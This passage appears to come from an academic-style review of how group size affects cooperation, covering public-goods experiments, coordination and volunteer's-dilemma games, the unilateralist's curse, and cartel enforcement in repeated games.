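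Results from single-round experiments are less consistent. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, gave online participants ten cents each and an MPCR of 0.5, and found that groups of 40 gave significantly more than groups of 4. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, had 820 online participants and an MPCR of 0.4, and found no significant difference between groups of 4, 20 and 40, which gave 68, 70 and 66 percent respectively. Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis of 27 experiments, most of them with repeated rounds, found a positive effect of size that was significant only at the 10 percent level. Adding members while the MPCR stays the same thus seems to raise giving modestly, if at all, and mostly where the MPCR is low.

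Some goods stop improving once enough people have contributed, as when a hospital needs 50 litres of blood and has no use for more. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found that middle-sized groups cooperated most over a good of this kind. A follow-up by Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, did not find that peak. It put the same people into groups of eight different sizes, from 40 down to 5, and cooperation was higher in the larger groups whether the benefit levelled off at 10 contributors or at 20. About half of those who finished never cooperated, and just under a tenth always did. The sessions ran from the largest group to the smallest over several months, so the results could also be explained by people becoming less willing to cooperate over time.

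### Pairs cooperate most when the return is high

Few of these experiments included groups smaller than four. Nosenzo and colleagues filled that gap with 364 students in Nottingham, who played ten rounds in fixed groups without being able to talk. With an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 8 gave 23 percent and groups of 4 gave 11 percent, in line with the earlier results. With an MPCR of 0.75 the effect reversed:

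| Members | Groups | First round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 77% | 72% |
| 3 | 20 | 71% | 55% |
| 4 | 18 | 74% | 65% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 49% |

Groups of all sizes began giving at roughly the same level. Pairs kept this up until the last round, while giving declined in the other groups, fastest in the groups of 8. Nosenzo and colleagues think that group size has two opposite effects. The larger total benefit makes people in larger groups more willing to give at the start, but giving is harder to sustain in those groups. When people give three quarters of their tokens to the group from the first round, giving can fall much further than it can rise.

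The evidence that pairs give more than groups of 8 is fairly strong, but the sizes in between are harder to rank. Groups of 3 gave less than groups of 4, and the difference between pairs and groups of 4 was not statistically significant. In an earlier one-round experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2002), pairs also gave slightly more than groups of 4, but again the difference was not significant. Carpenter (2007) found that at an MPCR of 0.75, groups of 10 gave 70 percent and groups of 5 gave 50 percent, but the experiment had too few independent groups to rule out chance. Pairs can't be included in the comparison at an MPCR of 0.30, because a token would bring the two members a total of only 0.60, and neither should want the other to give it.

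### The same total benefit divided among more people

Olson's first reason for expecting large groups to fail was that each member gets a smaller share. Testing this requires keeping the total return on a token constant while adding members. In Isaac and Walker's 1988 experiments, a token returned a total of 3 to a group of 4 with an MPCR of 0.75 and to a group of 10 with an MPCR of 0.30. The group of 4 gave 50 percent of their tokens, and the group of 10 gave 29 percent. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups do worse when the return to each member falls with size, and found no significant evidence that group size alone reduces giving.

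Once groups are large, dividing the same total return among more people seems to matter much less. In the 1994 experiments, each token given returned a total of 30 both to groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.75, which gave 39 percent, and to groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.30, which gave 40 percent. The German results show the same pattern at much lower returns. When each euro given returned a total of 1.20, groups of 20, 30 and 60, with MPCRs of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, gave 12, 10 and 11 percent. But groups of 8 gave twice as much as groups of 100 when the total return was 2 in both.

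The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), had a thousand players and ran one round a day for two weeks. The MPCR was 0.1 in a group of 100 and 0.01 in a group of 1,000, so a member of the larger group got back only a tenth as much of each point given. Average giving was still indistinguishable between them. However, there was only one group of 1,000. Every point given also created 10 points in total, so the result is not evidence that a thousand people would give as readily to a good worth barely more than they put in.

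In the one-round comparison by Wu and colleagues, groups of 4 gave 68 percent. Groups of 20 with the same total return gave much less, 55 percent. Groups of 40 gave 64 percent, which was not significantly different from either. The drop from 4 to 20 fits Olson's argument, but the lack of a further drop at 40 does not.

When members divide a fixed return in the public-goods game, giving also becomes more costly as the group grows, because less of each token comes back to the giver. Barcelo and Capraro avoided this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player could pay 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to divide. The payer got nothing back, so the cost to the payer and the total benefit were the same at every group size. Pairs cooperated significantly more than groups of 11. Barcelo and Capraro also cite a repeated version with two to five players, in which pairs cooperated more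 than groups of 3, but groups of 3 cooperated about as much as groups of 4 or 5. If group size alone reduces cooperation, much of the reduction may come with the third member.

### Why numbers change what people give

Many people are conditional cooperators: they give as long as others do. They cut back when others give less than they do, which explains why giving declines over the rounds. This may also explain the advantage of pairs. If one person in ten never gives, the chance that a group contains no such person is 81 percent for a pair, 66 percent for a group of 4 and 43 percent for a group of 8. Also, a person in a pair who stops giving hurts only the partner who let them down, while in a larger group they also hurt the members who are still giving.

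This can't be the whole explanation. A group of 100 is practically certain to contain people who never give, yet Diederich and colleagues found that giving declined more slowly in groups of 100 than in groups of 10. Not everyone responds to the group, either. In the two-week experiments by Pereda and colleagues, about 37 percent of participants gave amounts that tracked the group's average, while more than half gave amounts that didn't correlate with what others did. Participants also moved toward giving everything or nothing when they saw how many people had given each amount instead of the average.

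Another explanation is that people give when they can easily see that everyone would gain from giving together. With an MPCR of 0.30, someone who gives a token loses 0.70 and recovers it if the others give a total of 2.33 tokens. The others must therefore give an average of 0.78 tokens each in a group of 4, but only 0.02 in a group of 100. Isaac and colleagues reasoned that a large group should lose this advantage if its MPCR was low enough. They gave groups of 40 an MPCR of 0.03, which raised the required average to 0.83 tokens, and giving fell steeply over the rounds.

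Weimann and colleagues measure how visible the joint gain is by how far the MPCR exceeds 1/n, the level at which giving breaks even for the group. The excess is 0.01 both for 20 people with an MPCR of 0.06 and for 100 people with an MPCR of 0.02, and these groups gave almost the same, 12 and 13 percent. After allowing for diminishing effects, this measure predicted giving better than the alternatives in ten of twelve statistical comparisons. The measure is indirect, because the experiment did not record what participants noticed. Wu and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs. In groups of 20 that divided a fixed return, participants were less confident that the group could maximise its earnings, expected less from others and saw more conflict of interest than participants in groups of 4. These beliefs statistically accounted for their lower giving.

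Concern for other people's earnings probably also plays a part. With a fixed MPCR, each token helps more people as the group grows, so someone who cares about the total should give more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total benefit of cooperating was the same in pairs as in groups of 11, so this motive does not explain why pairs cooperated more. A dislike of unequal earnings might explain it. If everyone else cooperates, a player who holds back ends up 40 cents ahead of the partner in a pair, but only 13 cents ahead of each other player in a group of 11. On its own, that dislike would produce no effect of group size in the public-goods game, where holding back a token always puts a player one token ahead. Barcelo and Capraro point out that a model combining the two motives predicts both results.

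Some participants may give because they don't understand that it costs them money. Isaac and colleagues tested this by handing out a sheet that showed when an individual and the group would earn the most and the least. Giving did not change significantly. They also let experienced players continue for 40 or 60 rounds, and giving declined more slowly the longer the game was due to last. If people were only learning that giving doesn't pay, the decline should have depended only on how many rounds they had played. Barcelo and Capraro excluded anyone who failed a test of the rules and still found that larger groups gave more. Confusion may nevertheless raise giving at every group size, since a person can pass the test and still misjudge their own interest.

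### What carries over to firms and states

A handful of firms or states corresponds to groups of two to eight, and there is less evidence for groups of that size than the number of participants suggests. The Nottingham results at the high MPCR rest on 66 groups of students. All members had the same number of tokens and the same return, and they knew which round would be the last. Firms and states usually differ in size and in what they stand to gain, and they seldom know when their dealings will end.

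The stakes were also small. Participants in the main German experiments earned about 15 euros for 90 minutes. Course credit and cash produced similar results, which suggests that the kind of reward matters little, but people may be less generous when they have much more to lose, such as a business or a war.

The public-goods game leaves out several features of decisions by firms and governments. A student who gives up a euro in the game gives up their own money and may enjoy doing so, whereas a manager who gives up profit is spending the owners' money, and a minister may have to defend a concession to parliament or voters. Organisations also have staff who can work out the dominant strategy, so they may be less likely to give out of confusion or a warm glow. But they can adopt written commitments that still hold when people's moods change. Experiments on competing sellers resemble the position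 of firms more closely, although the players are usually individuals too.

The most serious limitation is that the experiments leave out negotiation. Nosenzo and colleagues allowed no communication, and participants did not know who was in their group. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that such games describe large groups much better than small ones, whose members normally know each other, talk and care about their reputations. Face-to-face communication raises cooperation considerably. Olson thought social pressure among people who know each other was one of the main advantages of small groups, and the experiments remove it. A hundred anonymous students may give as much as eight, but the chief executives of eight companies can meet and negotiate, which the students could not do.

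## Goods that depend on the weakest, the best or the boldest member

In the public-goods game, contributions add up, but many collective goods work differently. A quarantine protects a region only as well as its most careless border post does, and AI safety would be similar if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. A vaccine benefits everyone once a single laboratory has found it. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways of combining members' efforts: taking the sum, the weakest or the best. If three members make efforts of 3, 5 and 8, the group gets 16 under the sum, 3 under the weakest effort and 8 under the best.

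If each member's effort is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, increasing the group from two members to ten lowers the average lowest effort from 3.3 to 0.9 and raises the average highest effort from 6.7 to 9.1.

But members also respond to the rule. In the giving model, ten members with incomes of 100 gave a total of 90.9 when their gifts were added together. If only the largest gift counts, one member gives 50 and the rest give nothing. The giver has a satisfaction score of 50 and everyone else has 70.7, so each member would rather someone else gave. If only the smallest gift counts, all ten can give 50 each, and nobody gains by giving less, because they would also get less of the good. Under this rule, no other set of gifts would serve the group better, whatever the group's size. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this reasoning in *An Experimental Evaluation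 of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved in turn. As they expected, free riding was least common under the weakest-effort rule and most common under the best-effort rule.

Under the weakest-effort rule, however, any lower common gift is also an equilibrium. If one of the ten members gives only 10, the others have no reason to give more than 10.

### When one failure is enough

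Suppose a good requires every member to comply, and each does so with probability 0.95. If failures are independent, the chance that all comply is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86 percent for 3 members and 60 percent for 10. Each member of the group of ten would have to be 98.5 percent reliable for it to do as well as the group of three. Group size matters less if failures have a common cause. If the members always fail together, the chance of full compliance is 95 percent at any size.

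A member who expects somebody else to fail also has less reason to comply. The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

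Choosing 7 instead of 1 therefore gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. If these were the only two options, 7 would be the better choice for a student who was more than 50 percent sure that all the others would choose it. A student with one partner would need to be more than 50 percent sure of that person, while a student in a group of 16 would need to be more than 95 percent sure of each of the other 15.

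All seven groups of 14 to 16 did badly, with the lowest effort at 1 in each of them after the third round. The students apparently knew which outcome was best but didn't trust everyone else to aim for it. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that when effort cost nothing, 96 percent of students were choosing 7 by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84 percent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

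Twelve of the 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. Pairs whose members changed every round showed no clear trend, so having only two members wasn't enough to reach it. A student with a fixed partner can choose a high effort at a small loss for a round or two and hope that the partner will follow. If partners change every round, someone else gets the benefit.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from this and similar experiments. The table shows how often the lowest effort in the fifth round was the best or the worst possible:

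| Members | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

This effect of group size is much stronger than any in the public-goods game, and a large part of it comes with the third member. There are few groups of 8 or 9, but their results agree with those of the larger groups. The effect also depends on how pay is set. In related experiments that Crawford describes, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. One timid member can't drag down a median, and groups of nine settled at whatever median they started with.

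Most of these groups could not communicate. Weber cites evidence that talking helps small groups coordinate, but that large groups still find it difficult. Changing the incentives has also improved coordination in groups of seven or eight.

### Starting small and growing slowly

Weber suspected that large firms manage to coordinate because most of them began small. To test this, each session started with only two of its twelve students playing. The others joined after five or six rounds, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round.

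When the nine groups that grew slowly reached twelve members, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them, and 5 and 3 in two others. In the other four it eventually fell to 1, as it did in all five groups that started with twelve members. Slow growth therefore helped some groups, but not reliably. With each session counted as one observation, the difference between the two kinds of group was only marginally significant (p = 0.1).

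Growth failed completely when newcomers had waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's past. In all three such sessions, the lowest effort was 1 by the time the group had eight members. Shared history can also do harm. In one session the lowest effort fell by one when somebody joined, and members came to expect the drop and lowered their efforts in advance.

People may not realise how slowly they need to add members. In another experiment, Weber let one participant act as manager and decide when the group would grow. All four managers expanded too quickly, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two of them started again at a slower pace and reached groups of twelve whose lowest efforts were 6 and 7.

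In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let participants control group size by leaving their group or merging it with another. Larger groups could earn more, which gave participants a reason to merge. In most of the experimental communities, large groups that made the best choice came to prevail. Small founding groups set a norm of high effort and did not panic when someone occasionally fell short, and most early doubters eventually conformed.

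These results favour starting with a few reliable members and admitting others once they have seen the arrangement work. But in the experiments, people outside the group couldn't spoil its result. Ten of Weber's students only watched while the first two built up trust. For some goods of this kind, everyone's effort matters from the start. A country that has not yet joined a quarantine, for example, can still spread the disease.

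### The volunteer's dilemma

Under the best-effort rule, everyone may wait for someone else to act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma, in 1985. Each of n members can act at a cost of c, and if at least one does, every member receives a benefit of b, which is greater than c. For example, when a street light breaks, only one person needs to report it.

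If the members can agree on who will act, the problem is solved, since that person prefers acting to having no benefit at all. Suppose instead that they are identical, cannot communicate, and each hold back with the same probability q. A member who acts gets b − c for certain. A member who holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium both choices must be equally good, because otherwise everyone would make the better one:

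b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

It follows that qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody acts with probability qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The probability that nobody volunteers rises with the number of members. If volunteering uses up a quarter of the volunteer's benefit, the probability is 6 percent for 2 members and 16 percent for 4, and it approaches 25 percent in very large groups.

This is because members are willing to leave the decision to chance only if the probability that nobody else acts is exactly c/b, which is 25 percent in the example, whatever the group's size. Each member of a larger group is also more likely to hold back, so the group fails more often. As Nöldeke and Peña point out, each member's expected payoff is nevertheless always b − c, because members of larger groups also bear the cost less often.

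### Why larger groups usually find a volunteer

In experiments, individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups also end up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the prediction. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports this result for groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds, with the cost of volunteering set at a quarter of the benefit.

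Goeree and colleagues explain this with the quantal response equilibrium model. It assumes that people usually choose the option that pays more but sometimes choose the other, especially when the two pay about the same. In the volunteer's dilemma, this randomness pulls everyone's chance of volunteering toward 50 percent. *Application*, a book chapter that reanalyses the data, uses the model to estimate that chance, and the last column of the table follows from its estimates.

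| Members | Each acts, standard equilibrium | Nobody acts, standard equilibrium | Each acts, with noisy choices | Nobody acts, with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

Noise in people's choices makes members of pairs less likely to act and members of large groups more likely to. In a group of twelve, raising each person's chance of acting from 12 to 20 percent cuts the chance of failure by two thirds, because any of the twelve might act when the standard theory expects them not to. The model fits the average rates well with a single number for the amount of noise, but individuals differ more than it predicts. Some may feel a warm glow from volunteering, and some may dislike paying when another volunteer has already done enough.

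*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) found volunteers in even larger groups. Participants in Amsterdam and Valencia decided once whether to pay a set cost, either 5 or 8 euros, so that everyone in their group would receive 10. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, although in the standard equilibrium a group of 15 has only a 52 percent chance of one at the lower cost and 21 percent at the higher. Among groups of three, only 67 percent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher.

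Large groups instead had too many volunteers. In groups of about 100, roughly one in five people paid the lower cost of 5 euros, though only one volunteer was needed. This waste was still a smaller loss than getting nothing. Groups of 15 earned over 90 percent of the maximum possible, while groups of three earned 61 percent at the lower cost and 34 percent at the higher one. But duplication could be a serious loss if each volunteer's effort is very expensive, as in developing a drug.

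A bystander is less likely to help when others are present, but Kopányi-Peuker notes that this does not show that victims in a crowd get less help. In a famous 1968 experiment, each group had only one real participant, and the others worked for the experimenters. The experiment could therefore measure how readily one person helped, but not whether anyone in a group of real bystanders would have helped.

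Giving people time to see whether someone else will act does not remove the problem. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all three. About 84 percent of groups succeeded, but two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. This result and the others for groups of three are most relevant to a handful of firms or states, unless one of them has enough at stake to act without waiting.

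### The unilateralist's curse

Groups can fail even when every member cares only about the common good, if any one of them can act for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each member follows their own judgment, such a group will act more often than is best. Whether it acts depends on its boldest member, the one with the most favourable estimate of the benefits, who is also the most likely to have overestimated them.

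The EA Forum's entry on the curse gives the example of rabbits in Australia, where one person's decision was enough to introduce them. One country might likewise use geoengineering to cool the climate, or one scientist might leak information about a weapon.

Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1. Each member estimates the value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each member then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one of n members makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841ⁿ, which is 29 percent for two members, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. Restraint is a weakest-effort good because one member's action undoes the restraint of all the others.

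Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members from acting alone on their own judgment. A group can apply it by talking before anyone acts, adopting a procedure for joint decisions, or making it a norm to defer to the others' views. A member who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, if others could have acted and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea.

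The same example shows what these remedies can achieve, and what they cost when an action would do good. The table compares an action whose true value is −1 with one whose true value is +1, in a group of five:

| Rule for a group of five | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may act if their estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any member may act if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
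| A majority must have estimates above 0 | 3% | 97% |
| All five must have estimates above 0 | Under 0.1% | 42% |

A unanimity rule prevents nearly all harmful actions but also blocks more than half of the beneficial ones. This is the main objection to deference, and it gets stronger as the group grows. With ten members, the rule would block 82 percent of beneficial actions. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and objects that people often invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

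A majority vote does well on both counts here, and so does a higher bar for acting alone, which needs no meeting. Both results depend on the members' errors being independent. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, a majority is as likely to be wrong as any one of them. Consultation can also be risky, since a scientist who asks colleagues whether to publish a dangerous discovery has already told them about it. Deference makes most sense when an action is hard to undo, such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which has never managed to eradicate them. A group that wrongly rejects a useful project can often reconsider it a year later.

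## Repeated dealings: how numbers affect the threat of retaliation

Two petrol stations that have agreed to keep their prices high face the same prisoner's dilemma every week. A station that cuts its price today can expect the other to do the same tomorrow, and that prospect may deter it. Taylor explains that voluntary cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rests on conditional strategies, in which members cooperate only if the others did so before. Adding members changes how much a member gains by cheating, how much retaliation hurts, and how likely the others are to notice the cheating.

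Under the grim trigger, the simplest conditional strategy, members cooperate until somebody cheats and never cooperate again after that. A cheat therefore gains in one period and loses in every later one. Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period counts today. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 100 next period is worth 90 now, and 100 in every period starting now is worth 1,000. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the risk that the dealings will end. If everybody knows which period is the last, nobody fears retaliation in it, so self-interested members cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

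Let the gain be what a member earns by cheating for one period, over and above its usual payoff, and the loss be what retaliation then costs it in every later period. Those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one period's loss today. Cheating doesn't pay if that is at least as much as the gain, which means that

δ ≥ gain / (gain + loss)

### Sellers who set prices and sellers who set quantities

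Suppose n sellers offer the same product at an agreed price and divide a total profit of π equally. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes every customer and earns almost π for one period. The others respond by cutting their own prices until nobody makes a profit. The gain is π − π/n and the loss is π/n, so the agreement holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum discount factor, δ, needed to sustain an agreement is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. How many sellers can keep to an agreement depends heavily on how fast they respond. Suppose each seller values a profit one year away at 90 percent of the same profit today. If rivals take a year to react, the agreement can include ten sellers. If they take two years, δ falls to 0.81 and the limit is five. If they react within a month, the agreement can include more than a hundred.

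Oil producers and fishing fleets decide how much to sell, and the market sets the price. Suppose the price is 24 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Two sellers do best together if each produces 6, which makes the price 12 and gives each a profit of 72. If one cheats, its best output is 9, which lowers the price to 9 and earns it 81. The agreement then ends, and in equilibrium each seller produces 8 and earns 64. The cheat gains 9 once and loses 8 in every later period, so the agreement holds if the discount factor δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

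The general case works the same way. When demand is a straight line and all sellers have the same constant unit cost, each one's profit, in suitable units, is 1/(4n) under the agreement, (n + 1)²/(16n²) for a cheat and 1/(n + 1)² during retaliation. Putting these into the condition above gives

δ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1)

The table shows the gain and the loss as percentages of what a seller earns by keeping to the agreement.

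| Sellers | Setting prices: gain | Loss | δ needed | Setting quantities: gain | Loss | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 12.5% | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 300% | 100% | 0.75 | 56% | 36% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 900% | 100% | 0.90 | 203% | 67% | 0.75 |

A price-cutter takes the whole market, so its gain grows quickly with the number of sellers. A seller that raises its output pushes down the price of everything it sells, which limits its gain. Retaliation is also milder when sellers choose quantities, because they still earn something afterwards. With two sellers, this milder retaliation slightly outweighs the smaller temptation, so price-setters need a little less patience to cooperate than quantity-setters. With more sellers, the difference in temptation matters more, and price-setters need more patience. In both cases, the minimum patience required approaches 1 as the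 number of sellers grows.

*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) points to standard models of competing sellers in which larger groups need less patience, not more. Unlike contributors to a non-rival good, these sellers compete for a rival benefit.

### Why a large group can keep up a public good

*The effect of group size on public good provision* (Pecorino, 1999) studied a repeated game in which members pay for a public good and stop cooperating if somebody cheats. If the amount of the good stays fixed as the group grows, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls toward zero. Each member's share of the bill shrinks, so cheating saves less, but losing the good does just as much harm. Pecorino then let the group buy more of the good as it grew, and found that some discount factors below 1 could still sustain cooperation in an indefinitely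 large group.

The earlier giving model, with equal incomes of 100, shows the second result. In a group of ten, each member scored 158 if all gave half their income and 91 if each chose their own gift. A member who gives nothing while the others keep giving half scores 212. If we treat these scores as payoffs and assume that members return to 91 once cooperation ends, cooperation holds when δ is at least 0.45. The threshold is 0.51 for two members, 0.53 for four and 0.34 for a hundred, and it approaches 0.29 as the group grows further. A large group that is already cooperating therefore needs less patience than a pair to keep cooperating.

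Even when the good is rival, adding members raises the δ needed for cooperation only up to a limit. In the earlier public-goods example, where members divide a total return of 1.6 per token, cooperation requires a δ of 0.50 with 4 members and 0.62 with 40, and never more than 0.625 however large the group.

### Why reciprocity rarely gets started in a large group

In a 1988 evolutionary model, by contrast, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that reciprocators have great difficulty spreading among free riders as groups get larger. Reciprocators keep cooperating as long as enough others do. In the model, groups form at random from a large population, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then break up, and strategies that earn more become more common.

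If one person in ten is a reciprocator, the chance that all of a reciprocator's partners are also reciprocators is 10 percent in a pair, 0.1 percent in a group of four and one in a billion in a group of ten. Reciprocators who insist on full cooperation therefore almost never find it in a large group. Those who tolerate a few free riders succeed more often, but the free riders in their groups do better than they do.

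The two models differ mainly in their starting points. Pecorino starts with a group in which everybody cooperates and asks whether anyone would gain by stopping, while Boyd and Richerson start with a population of free riders. Pecorino's members also look ahead and know that a single lapse will end cooperation for everyone, whereas in Boyd and Richerson's model strategies spread only because they have paid off. Boyd and Richerson also divide the benefit of each cooperative act among the members, but this difference matters less, as the example with a total return of 1.6 shows.

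People who can plan ahead similarly struggle to start cooperating, because they don't know what the others intend. Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculate how patient a player must be to risk cooperating when each of the other players is equally likely to use the grim trigger or never cooperate. In their basic game, a δ of 0.5 is enough at every group size if everyone trusts everyone else. When players are unsure about each other, a player needs a δ of 0.67 in a pair, 0.89 in a group of four and 0.996 in a group of nine, because the chance that all eight others mean to cooperate is only one in 256.

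Their experiment kept the main payoffs the same in groups of two to nine. In the basic version, players earned at a rate of 14 each if all cooperated and 10 each if nobody did, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Each game lasted a minute on average and ended at a random moment, and players could switch at any time. Players had far more reason to care about the future than the theory requires to sustain cooperation. Cooperation still fell steadily with group size, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but larger groups did not.

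If players fail to cooperate because they doubt one another, talking should help. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) ran repeated games with two, four and ten players and also found less cooperation in larger groups. In one version of the game, less than 1 percent of choices were cooperative once play was under way. When players could exchange messages before the start, that figure rose to 80 percent, and 95 percent of first choices were cooperative. Messages can remove doubts about what others intend, but they don't make cheating less profitable, and they no longer helped when the researchers lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium.

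### When nobody can tell who cheated

So far we have assumed that everyone knows at once when somebody cheats. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main problem for a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to limit competition, is secret price cutting. Sellers often have to infer these cuts from their own sales, which also rise and fall for other reasons.

Suppose one of several equal sellers secretly lowers its price and sells 20 percent more, taking the customers evenly from the rest. A single rival would lose 20 percent of its sales. With three rivals, each would lose 6.7 percent, and with nine, each would lose 2.2 percent. If sales normally vary by 5 percent from month to month, a single rival will notice the loss, but nine rivals probably won't. Any of the nine that suspects something has nine possible culprits. If all ten sellers honestly shared their sales figures, they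 could identify the cheat immediately.

Even knowing who cheated may not be enough, because retaliation also hurts the innocent, as it does in the public-goods game. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) point out in *Institutional authority and collusion* that retaliating by cutting prices or raising output hurts every seller in the market.

Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this kind of collective punishment in 1984. In their model, sellers see only the market price, which may be low because somebody sold more than agreed or because demand was weak. When the price falls very low, they compete hard for a fixed time, then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand triggers every price war. The sellers still have to respond to low prices this way, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

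These mistakes do more damage in larger groups. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance per period of a mishap that looks like cheating, and any mishap sets off ten periods of punishment. A pair then spends 83 percent of its time cooperating, a group of four 72 percent, a group of ten 51 percent and a group of a hundred 14 percent.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that a large group can't solve this problem by overlooking isolated failures and punishing only when many happen together. In a large group, one more failure hardly ever determines whether the group punishes. If the group sets the limit on failures high enough that it rarely punishes by accident, a cheat runs almost no risk of triggering punishment, so only an enormous punishment would deter anyone. For that to work, members would need patience that grows exponentially with their number,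 which no real group is likely to have.

Sugaya and Wolitzky note that without noise, a group of any size needs only a public announcement each period of whether anybody cheated, since one member's cheating always changes the announcement. With noise, the information the group needs grows in proportion to its size. They show that cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, where δ measures the members' patience, N is the number of members, and C measures how much the public information reveals about their actions. More patience or better information can therefore make up for greater numbers.

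Random audits are close to the best way to provide that information, though someone has to pay for them. If a group audits a tenth of its members each period and penalises only those it catches, a member's risk stays at one in ten however large the group becomes. But if it always audits ten members, the risk falls from one in ten in a group of a hundred to one in a thousand in a group of ten thousand.

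Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel that organises more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian output. It monitors its members' sales and can have a rule-breaker's sugar shack searched, the syrup impounded and eventually the farm seized. Members seem to have much more reason to fear these penalties than a price war. Few private cartels could use such penalties, so although the example shows what large groups need, they usually can't arrange it for themselves.

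*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a related conclusion using differential privacy, a concept from computer science. In these games, it means that one player's action barely changes the probability of anything the others observe. If that effect shrinks toward zero as the group grows, players behave almost as if they would never meet again.

*Imperfect Monitoring and the Free-rider Problem in Tariff Lobbying* shows that noise also changes Pecorino's result. In Pecorino's original model, cooperation among lobbying firms need not break down as their number grows, but this no longer holds once noise is added. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models groups in which one contribution is enough for everybody. In some periods a member has nothing to contribute, and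 the others can't tell whether a member that gave nothing was unable or unwilling. Cooperation in this model is often easiest in medium-sized groups. The paper's examples include intelligence services that share information about a common threat.

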